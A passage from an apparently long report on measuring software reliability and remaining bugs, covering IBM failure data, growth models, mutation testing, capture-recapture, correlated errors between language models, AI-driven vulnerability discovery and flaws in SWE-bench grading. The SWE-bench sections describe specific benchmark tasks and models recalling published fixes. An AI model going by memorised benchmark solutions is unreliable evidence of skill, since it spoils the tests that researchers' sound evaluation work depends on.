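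Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three, and 11,844 groups had none. The remaining groups, whose programs shared bugs, must then have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, which every agent had read. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) also found measurable gains from combining AI-written programs, though their size depended strongly on the specification, the programming language and how the models generated the code.

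### How rarely most bugs cause failures

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of how often individual bugs had caused failures in nine of the company's most widely used software products. IBM charged customers by machine usage, so Adams could relate failures to time in use, which few researchers have been able to do before or since. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce the results. Averaged over the nine products, they are:

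| Average time between failures from one such bug (years of use) | Share of bugs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the bugs would each cause a failure for a typical user only about once in 5,000 years. The 1.4% of bugs that caused failures most often accounted for more than half of the failures. The nine products had very similar distributions of failure rates across bugs, although they ranged from an operating system to a compiler.

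A program can therefore have many bugs and still be reliable. A program with 100 bugs of the rarest type would fail about once in 50 years of use, while a program with a single bug from the bottom row would fail every 19 months. Total failures also rise with the number of users. If a million people run a program around the clock, a bug that causes one failure in 5,000 years of use will cause about 200 failures a year.

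Long success in use is therefore weak evidence that a program has no bugs. Cobb and Mills report that millions of people had used the 63,000-line software in IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter for more than six years with no reported failures. That is excellent reliability for a program six times as long as Marcus asked for, but the software may still have had bugs that nobody ran into or bothered to report.

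Cobb and Mills recommend drawing tests at random from expected use, because frequent failures then turn up first. Using Adams's data, they calculate that fixing a bug found this way adds 21 times as much to the average time between failures as fixing one found by covering every path through the code. The figure rests on the crude assumption that coverage tests are equally likely to find any bug, but the direction of the effect is convincing. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) cites Adams for a finding that one correction in seven was itself faulty, so fixing a bug that causes a failure only once in 5,000 years of use could easily make a program worse.

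Jones calls the IBM data set tiny but one of the few publicly available with usage data. The data set also describes human-written mainframe software from the 1970s. Coding agents may leave a different mix of frequent and rare bugs, especially if they test heavily and remove the frequent ones before delivery.

### Reliability growth models

The rule of three applies to a program that nobody changes. In practice, developers fix each bug as it appears and want to know how reliable the repaired program is. Reliability growth models estimate this from the times between failures, which should get longer as bugs are fixed.

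In the simple exponential model, the expected number of failures by time *t* is *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)), where *a* is the number of bugs that would eventually cause a failure and *b* is the rate at which each one causes it. Suppose *a* is estimated to be 100, and half of those bugs appeared in the first 1,000 hours. At that point the program fails about every 29 hours. After 5,000 hours, about three bugs remain and the program fails about every 460 hours.

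Tandem Computers (1996), a maker of fault-tolerant machines, compared nine growth models and found that this simple one gave the most stable and accurate predictions. Testing time had to be measured in hours of processor use, since calendar time and the number of test cases did not give credible results. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, agree that growth models can predict reliability accurately, given a reasonable amount of failure data from representative use. Bug counts from before release are a poor substitute. In a large commercial system that Fenton had studied, nearly all the bugs found before release were in modules that later had almost no failures in operation, possibly because those modules had received the most testing.

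The exponential model assumes that all bugs are equally likely to cause a failure, which Adams's table contradicts. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so later repairs improve reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to six experimental programs and extended the curves to aircraft-level reliability. Finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach that level would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

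The method gives usable numbers at ordinary levels of reliability. One research program in Cobb and Mills's survey had 12,000 lines, close to the length in Marcus's claim. Its testers ran 989 test cases, found 36 failures along the way, and certified the program's reliability at 0.9978, or about one failure in 450 uses. A program that fails that often could be good enough as an office tool, but it is far from bug-free.

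The central assumption of these models is that today's program is yesterday's program with one bug fewer. A coding agent that rewrites part of the program every day undermines that assumption. The rewritten parts may have lost old bugs and gained new ones, and the record of their past failures describes code that no longer exists. Littlewood and Strigini point out a problem even with conventional repairs: most models assume that every fix works or average the effects of good and bad fixes, although a bad fix can do unlimited damage. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterward without a failure.

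If a program is rewritten daily and each version runs on 1,000 machines, a version accumulates at most 24,000 hours of use before it is replaced. Even if it never fails, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, based on that use alone, cannot fall below one failure in 8,000 hours, however many years the project continues. Developers can lower this bound by leaving a version unchanged for longer, or by changing only parts that affect the rest of the program in simple, well-understood ways, so that some of the earlier evidence still applies.

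### The reliability of the AI

Marcus's word "reliably" describes the AI, and one program's failure rate doesn't measure that. To measure the AI's reliability, a judge has to treat each whole program as a single trial and record whether the program meets the chosen standard.

If only 90% of an AI's programs met the standard, the chance of 29 successes in 29 independent attempts would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%. A perfect score on 29 attempts, the minimum needed, therefore shows with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the AI's programs meet the standard. If one program falls short, the same claim requires 45 successes out of 46. Showing 99% takes 299 successes in a row. The 2024 bet's pass mark for mathematics, 20 papers out of 20, would support a claim of only about 86%.

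These are cautious lower bounds. Littlewood and Strigini give (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as a best guess of the probability that the next program will succeed, if the method has succeeded in all *n* trials and there was no prior opinion about it. After 29 successes, that is about 97%.

Each program must also be tested separately before it counts as a success. If the standard is fewer than one failure in 1,000 runs, each program must complete about 3,000 runs without a failure, drawn from its own operational profile, or about 87,000 runs for all 29. If the standard is literally "bug-free", no number of runs without a failure is normally enough.

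The attempts must also be a fair sample of the programs that the claim covers. Repeated-trial scores don't provide such a sample, because they record how often an AI succeeds at the same task. Twenty-nine good web applications are weak evidence of how well the AI would write a compiler, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are. It is similarly unclear whether any earlier result applies to a new version of the underlying model. Twenty-nine good daily releases of one program would not count as 29 attempts either, because each release inherits most of its code and hidden bugs from the day before.

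## Counting the bugs that remain, with human code as the yardstick

The human-parity reading of "bug-free" compares the number of bugs in an AI's program with the number a competent team would have left. Testers can count only the bugs they find in either program, so they have to estimate how many they missed. They have several ways to do this, all of which assume that the missed bugs resemble the found ones in some respect.

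### Planting bugs on purpose

One way to measure how well testers find bugs is to plant some and count how many they find. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this method, known as fault seeding, in the early 1970s. Suppose a colleague plants 50 bugs in a program, and the testers find 40 of them along with 20 real ones. They found 80% of the planted bugs. If they are equally good at finding real bugs, the 20 they found are 80% of 25, so 5 remain.

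The planted bugs are probably easier to find than the real ones, which would make the estimate too low. The real bugs that survive in a program are often ones that nobody would have thought to plant. If the 20 real bugs that the testers found were only 40% of the total, the program started with 50, and 30 remain.

Mutation testing automates the planting of bugs. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described it in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a `<` in place of a `<=`, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails, it has "killed" that mutant. The share of mutants killed is a score for the tests, and a low score means they would miss many small mistakes.

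The method assumes that tests good enough to catch small artificial mistakes, called mutants, will also catch real ones. René Just and colleagues checked this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), using 357 real bugs from five Java programs. For 73% of the bugs, tests that exposed the bug also caught additional mutants of the common kinds. This is decent support for the method, but common mutants didn't represent the other 27%.

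The comma bug in `write_row` is one example. A tool could change the function's comma to a semicolon or make it drop the last field, and the `Ada,London` test would kill both mutants. The tests would get a perfect score with the comma bug still in the code, because mutation mostly alters existing code and this bug comes from missing code.

Scores can also be too low, because some mutants behave the same as the original program and no test can kill them. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for identifying them all.

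### Two reviewers and the bugs they share

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked ones in a second catch. In software inspection, where people read code or documents to look for bugs, the second reviewer's list serves as the second catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates this use of the method to 1992.

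Suppose one reviewer finds 40 bugs, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first one's 40, or half. If that reviewer finds half of all bugs, the 30 on the second list are half of a total of 60:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the reviewers have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different bugs, so an estimated 10 remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that every bug is equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. If both find the same easy bugs, the lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. For example, the program might have 19 easy bugs, which both reviewers find, and 231 hard ones, of which the first finds 21 and the second 11. By chance, they would have about one hard bug in common (21 × 11 / 231). The lists would again have 40 and 30 bugs with 20 in common, but the program would have 250 bugs, 200 of them unseen.

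*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found this bias when it compared several versions of the method on data from real inspections. None was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the estimates were substantially too low.

The estimate can also be too high. Reviewers who look for different kinds of bug will find few of the same ones, even if together they find most of the bugs. False alarms also raise the estimate. If each reviewer in the first example also lists 10 things that aren't bugs, and none of these are on both lists, the estimate rises to 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. This matters if the reviewers are language models, because *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically reject some correct code. More elaborate prompts can make them do it more often.

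### Fuzzing and undiscovered species

Differential testing lets fuzzing find wrong outputs as well as crashes and hangs. A tester runs two programs written to the same specification on the same inputs and investigates every difference in their outputs. At least one program must be wrong unless the specification allows both outputs. Researchers have found hundreds of compiler bugs this way, but it misses any bug that makes both programs give the same wrong output.

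A fuzzer that has stopped finding bugs may have found nearly all that it can reach, or it may need more time. In *STADS* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme used statistics from ecology to tell these apart. Biologists have long used the species they have seen to estimate how many they haven't, and almost all of the information comes from the rare ones. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find.

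In fuzzing, a "species" can be a path through the program's code or a distinct kind of failure. Let *n* be the number of inputs so far, *f*₁ the number of species seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. The chance that the next input reveals a new species is about *f*₁/*n*. A common estimate of the number of species still unseen is *f*₀ = *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), which tends to be too low. The expected number of new species in the next *m* inputs is then

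*f*₀ × [1 − (1 − *f*₁/(*n* *f*₀ + *f*₁))^*m*].

Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs and reached 20 paths exactly once and 10 exactly twice. The next input has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of taking a new path. An estimated 20 paths remain undiscovered, and another million inputs should reveal about 13 of them, which can help a tester decide whether to continue.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the same statistics to mutants, treating each killed mutant as a species, to estimate how many mutants the tests could ever kill. This helps account for mutants that no test can kill because their changes don't affect the program's behavior.

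Böhme argues that testing can therefore show that bugs are absent with a certain likelihood. This somewhat overstates the result, because the likelihood refers only to the next generated input, and a program in use may receive billions. It also applies only to inputs like the fuzzer's, and many fuzzers change how they generate inputs as they run, which biases the estimate. Finally, a new bug may appear on a path that has already been tested. For example, a row containing `Lovelace, Ada` fails but takes the same path through `write_row` as a row that works.

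### Programs that fail together

Capture–recapture and differential testing both depend on mistakes being independent. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programmers who work separately make independent mistakes. Their 27 programmers were students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, who were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each wrote a Pascal program of 327 to 1,004 lines for the interceptor-missile task that Ron and colleagues later gave to coding agents.

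Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same bugs from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Twenty-three were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed.

Two or more of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that about 127 such inputs would be expected if the failures were independent. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

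About half of the 45 bugs that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes wrong with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot the case where the angle between them is 180 degrees. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several bugs with other programs.

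Knight and Leveson suggested that different people make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They did not blame the specification, which earlier use had already "debugged". They also suggested that compilers and tests may remove the unusual mistakes first and leave the common misconceptions behind. If so, the bugs that remain after testing are the ones a second programmer is most likely to share.

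Coding agents showed the same pattern in the experiment by Ron and colleagues. The agents' most common bug was also a mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. A smaller circle can sometimes contain the points, so these programs sometimes gave the wrong answer. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, and in 81 of them both failed on exactly the same inputs.

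The experiments also allow a rough comparison of people and AI on the same task. The students' programs averaged about 700 failures per million inputs, against 387 for the agents' programs. Six of 27 student programs had no failures, compared with 27 of 48 agent programs. But the agents' figures exclude 21 of their 69 attempts, and The Shape of Code notes that the agents, unlike the students, had no chance to fix programs that failed the acceptance tests. It adds that later studies of human programmers found much lower error rates than the 1986 one, so the students may have been an unusually weak baseline.

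### AI that checks AI

If people at different universities share half their bugs, two copies of one language model should share more. Suppose two runs of the same model each find 30 bugs in a program, with 28 in common. Capture–recapture estimates the total at 30 × 30 / 28, or about 32. The runs have already found 32 different bugs, so the estimate suggests that none remain. It would be the same if the program had a hundred more bugs that neither run could detect.

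Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a test question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. This agreement was stronger between models that were more accurate or shared characteristics, but it was also strong between some models with no publicly known connection. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but if this pattern holds for code, a second model will miss a larger share of them.

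*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem for software, because they offer only a few ways to be wrong and one wrong option may be especially tempting. A program can go wrong in many ways, so two faulty programs may give different wrong outputs for the same input, and differential testing still catches them. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a study of code from 12 models, notes that programs can also fail on the same tests because of different bugs. It found manual inspection the most reliable way to tell whether the bugs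 are the same.

Konstantinou and colleagues found that an AI's tests of its own code often share its mistakes too. Hamidi and colleagues gave models inputs known to trigger the hard-to-detect bugs in their study and an explicit description of the intended behavior, but the corrected tests still caught at most about 30% of the bugs. A clean report from an AI that reviewed its own program is therefore much weaker evidence about unseen bugs than one from a search that relies on something else, such as an existing program to compare with or tests written by people who never saw the code.

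### Human defect densities and their origins

Figures for how many bugs human programmers leave in their code are widely quoted, often without a date or source. The most popular, "15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of delivered code", comes from the first edition of Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* (1993). The second edition (2004) lowers the range to 1 to 25 and cites works going back to 1981. The usual "industry average" is therefore a summary of older studies that counted different things in different ways. McConnell also gives 1992 figures for Microsoft's applications of 10 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines during in-house testing and 0.5 after release.

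Open-source figures often come from Coverity, a company that sold a tool for static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. *Coverity Scan: 2013 Open Source Report* gives 0.59 defects per thousand lines for open-source projects and 0.72 for commercial ones. These figures include only defects the tool could detect, such as memory leaks and uses of missing data. The tool had no specification to check against, so it would have had no basis for flagging `write_row`.

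The Space Shuttle's flight software is the usual example of nearly perfect code. Charles Fishman's article *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996) reports that the last three versions, each 420,000 lines long, had one error each, and that the last 11 versions had 17 errors in total. The second edition of *Code Complete* cites the article for "0 defects in 500,000 lines", which is slightly different from what it reported. Fishman also writes that comparable commercial programs would have 5,000 errors, or about 12 per thousand lines, but gives no source for that figure.

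| Code | Origin of the figure | Known bugs per thousand lines | Equivalent in 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical delivered software | McConnell, 1993 | 15–50 | 150–500 |
| Typical delivered software | McConnell, 2004 | 1–25 | 10–250 |
| Microsoft applications after release | McConnell, figure from 1992 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Open-source projects, static analysis only | Coverity, 2013 | 0.59 | 6 |
| Commercial projects, static analysis only | Coverity, 2013 | 0.72 | 7 |
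| Space Shuttle flight software | Fishman, 1996 | 0.002–0.004 | 0.02–0.04 |

By these figures, a typical human program of 10,000 lines is far from bug-free. The Shuttle's density is close to the 0.0035 bugs per thousand lines that an AI would need for an even chance of writing 20 such programs without a bug in any of them. But the Shuttle software employed about 260 people and cost $35 million a year, and the team maintained one program for decades. A standard of "no more bugs than a competent human team" could therefore mean hundreds of bugs or almost none, depending on the team and its budget.

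All of these are also counts of *known* bugs. A program that nobody has examined has a known defect density of zero.

### How AI changed the count

In 2026, AI began finding bugs in existing software so fast that the older counts look much too low. The best data are on vulnerabilities, the bugs that an attacker could exploit, because public catalogs give each one a CVE number. Vulnerabilities are a small part of all bugs, but people search harder for them than for most others.

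By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities had entered the catalogs, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, *Google*, 2026). Some of the rise has other causes. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) mentions that catalogers had added old records and widened their coverage, and that there is more software. Its June forecast of about 66,000 for the year was far below the mid-November count.

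Counts for single companies are more convincing, because changes in cataloging matter less. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October 2026, compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft credits language models for the volume. ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026) gives earlier monthly totals of 163 in April and 138 in May. Since Windows and Office did not become ten times worse over one summer, most of the increase must come from people searching harder and more effectively.

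Other large products had similar jumps. In July, Google fixed 433 security bugs in an update to its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Google had reported 401 of the 433 itself.

The Firefox browser comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its maker, Mozilla, searched version 148 with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and version 150 with the company's stronger Mythos Preview. The second search led to 271 fixes, more than ten times as many as the first, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* (2026). Versions so close together presumably share most of their code, so the stronger model raised the known defect density about tenfold with little change in the software,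 although Mozilla may also have searched longer the second time.

Finding so many possible bugs creates a problem of its own, since someone has to confirm them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, as part of a program called Project Glasswing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the totals for 2 November:

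| Entry in Anthropic's count | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Findings listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| of which duplicates | 1,654 |
| of which withdrawn | 419 |
| of which reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| of which not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| of which marked fixed | 217 |

The number of bugs found ranges from 217 to almost 38,000, depending on the row. The lowest figure is too strict because it leaves out real bugs that haven't been fixed yet. The highest includes many findings that nobody has checked. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them.

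Estimates of the share of findings that are real bugs also vary. Independent security firms had checked 1,752 of the more serious findings by May, and 90.6% were valid. The share was much lower for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl's developers decided 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had not decided on the other nine. A rejected report may still describe an ordinary bug. The results may also differ because heavily examined software like curl has fewer easy bugs left, so false alarms make up a larger share of the findings.

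VulnCheck treats the small number of fixes as evidence that the project has disappointed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) replies that part of this criticism goes beyond what Anthropic's figures support, and that the ledger omits bugs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, and VulnCheck suggests that other people were finding the same bugs first. If so, the duplicates are recaptures and could help to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain. The estimate would also require the number of bugs the other searchers found in the same projects, which the ledger does not provide.

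Most of the newly found flaws have done no known harm. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, roughly the same share as before the surge. This resembles Adams's finding at IBM that most bugs almost never cause a failure, though attackers, unlike ordinary users, choose which bugs to use.

These discoveries make comparisons with old figures for human code unfair to AI. Suppose a human program and an AI program each have 40 bugs. If testing found 10% of the bugs in the human program and an AI searcher finds 60% of those in the AI program, the counts are 4 and 24, so the AI program appears six times as buggy. A fair comparison needs humans and AI to write new programs to the same specification, the same searchers to spend equal effort on each program, and people to confirm the reported bugs.

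The choice of searcher can also favor the AI. A coding agent that reviews its own work has already removed many of the bugs its underlying model can recognize. If the judge then searches both programs with that model, it will find fewer bugs in the agent's program than in the human-written one, even if both have the same number left.

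## Experiments on small changes: tests passed against work that is correct

In most experiments on AI programming, the AI writes far fewer than 10,000 lines of code. It is usually asked to fix one bug or add one feature in an existing program, and the change is short enough for a person to read and judge. Researchers have therefore been able to measure how often a change that passes its tests is still wrong.

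### How SWE-bench grades a fix

SWE-bench, the best known of these benchmarks, appeared in 2023 and draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have since resolved. The AI gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the developers' fix, and has to write its own fix.

Hidden tests then check the result, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The others, called regression tests, pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, since a fix shouldn't break anything else. The AI's code has to pass every test in both groups.

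The developers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, not to judge other solutions. Some tests could reject correct solutions, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified.

The best score on this set rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. By 1 September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, where every model uses the same simple tools. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are close to the maximum.

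### Why OpenAI stopped using it

OpenAI had already given up on the benchmark in February, after auditing 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the developers' solution. For example, one issue is a request for a tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue. A correct fix fails if it has no function by that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features not described in the issue.

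The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed. But it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and OpenAI considered them extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or human. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI that now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of only 5–10%. An AI that solved every task except the 82 would score 83.6%. To score 97%, it would have to pass at least 67 of them.

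Memory is one likely explanation. The issues and the developers' fixes are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of them in detail. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Newer models may also be better at guessing what the tests require, so it isn't clear how much of the 97% comes from memory.

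OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Most of the flaws make correct work fail, but some make scores too high. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem reviewers chose most often was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete version could pass.

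### Passing fixes that were wrong

Researchers first measured the effect of weak tests on single functions. In 2023, the EvalPlus project expanded the tests for two popular sets of short programming exercises about 80-fold and showed that the original tests were too weak, according to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did something similar for SWE-bench in *UTBoost*. They had GPT-4o write extra tests, ran them on both the AI's fix and the developers' fix, and investigated by hand when the results differed. One issue asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. One AI's fix removed the missing values from *x* and *y* separately. It passed the original test, which had values missing from both lists, but when values were missing only from *x*, the lists ended up with different lengths and the function stopped with an error.

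*UTBoost* found tests this weak in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. The benchmark's software for reading test results also had bugs that made it count 79 wrong fixes as passing.

*SWE-ABS* searched more thoroughly for wrong fixes that pass the tests. GPT-5 wrote tests for the code that a fix affects. It then wrote deliberately wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them, much as in mutation testing. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 fixes that had passed the existing tests, written by the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. Nearly one in five failed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

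| Check | Passing fixes examined | Share that proved wrong or failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| All of the developers' tests, on fixes by three systems (PatchDiff) | 877 | 7.8% |
| Reading the fixes by hand, for one agent using GPT-4 | 251 | 12.75% |
| New tests for the 26 tasks with weak tests (*UTBoost*) | 584 | 15.7% |
| New tests across all 500 tasks (*SWE-ABS*) | 11,041 | 19.8% |

The GPT-4 figure comes from *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), which cites an earlier study. The shares depend heavily on how thoroughly the researchers checked for errors. When Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the *UTBoost* tests on their 11,041 fixes, only 105 (about 1%) failed.

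New tests can also reject correct work. *SWE-ABS* found 53 tasks where its tests depended on details specific to the developers' fix, and corrected them. Even without those tasks, the tests rejected 1,683 fixes, about 15% of the original total. The researchers read 100 of the rejected fixes and attributed 47% of the failures to faulty logic and 35% to handling the main case but missing others.

The paper's leading example is more debatable. It is a request for Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Another 25 fixes don't, so they fail if the password is stored as a number. That is a bug only if a password may be a number, which isn't stated in the issue as the paper summarizes it.

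*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that PatchDiff had the same difficulty on a larger scale. PatchDiff compared the 877 fixes with the developers' versions on generated tests, and 260 behaved suspiciously differently. Reviewers examined 77 of these, judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. If those 77 were typical, between 15% and 31% of the 877 fixes were wrong, depending on how many of the undecided cases were wrong. Both percentages include fixes that failed the developers' own tests.

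Almost all these fixes date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well get more of them right, but grading mistakes still happen with newer models. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in less common programming languages, repaired some of its tests and regraded the same fixes by Claude Opus 5.5. In one task, three fixes that had failed now passed. In another, a fix that had passed now failed, because the old tests had checked only some of the error types the task covered.

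### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, look at more than test results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 tasks. The fixes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 fixes, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

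The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' original fixes. All 47 had originally been merged, but the maintainers would have merged only 68% of them in this review. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) therefore scales its results so that a 68% merge rate counts as 100%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

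The maintainers rejected fixes because they didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or were poorly written, for example too wordy or out of keeping with the project's style. Only the first two reasons necessarily involve a bug, so a rejected fix didn't necessarily have one. The models also had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally revise a change after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the objections.

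Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built its FrontierCode benchmark around a maintainer's decision whether to accept a change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. They listed what they would require of a change and marked some requirements as blockers, such as passing hidden tests or leaving unrelated files alone. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocker, and otherwise earns points for meeting the other requirements, which include readability.

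FrontierCode also grades the AI's own tests, which must fail on the old code to show that they can detect the original problem. If a correct solution might fail a hidden test only because it uses a different function name, a language model can adapt the test to that solution.

In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on a new version, FrontierCode 2.0, which also tests whether a maintainer would merge the change. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and the company's previous model, Fable 5.1, at 32.4%. The two versions may differ in difficulty, so the June and November scores are not directly comparable.

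A low score on FrontierCode doesn't necessarily mean buggy code. One of the original tasks was to write a new function that prints every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same as if the function had printed every line, but the other lines could go to the wrong place if someone later changed where the function sends its text. The maintainers had made this flaw a blocker, so the solution failed.

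Snorkel AI's benchmark Senior SWE-Bench counts a solution as "basic" if it passes tests of the program's behavior, and as "tasteful" if it also avoids bloated code and follows the project's practices, as judged by language models. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the best basic score, 62.1%, but a tasteful score of 34.7%.

Models can rank very differently on the two scores. Ehrenberg's *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) reports an earlier comparison of four models, in which GPT-5.5 had the highest basic score (56.8%) and the lowest tasteful score (15.9%). The basic score is more relevant to bugs, and Opus 5 still failed 38% of the tasks by that measure.

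### One success in several tries, or success every time

These scores give the chance of success in a single try. For repeated tries, researchers use two other measures. pass@*k* is the share of tasks that an AI solves at least once in *k* tries, and pass^*k* is the share that it solves in all *k*. If every try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

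With Opus 5's tasteful score of 34.7% as *p*, three tries would give a pass@3 of 72% and a pass^3 of 4%.

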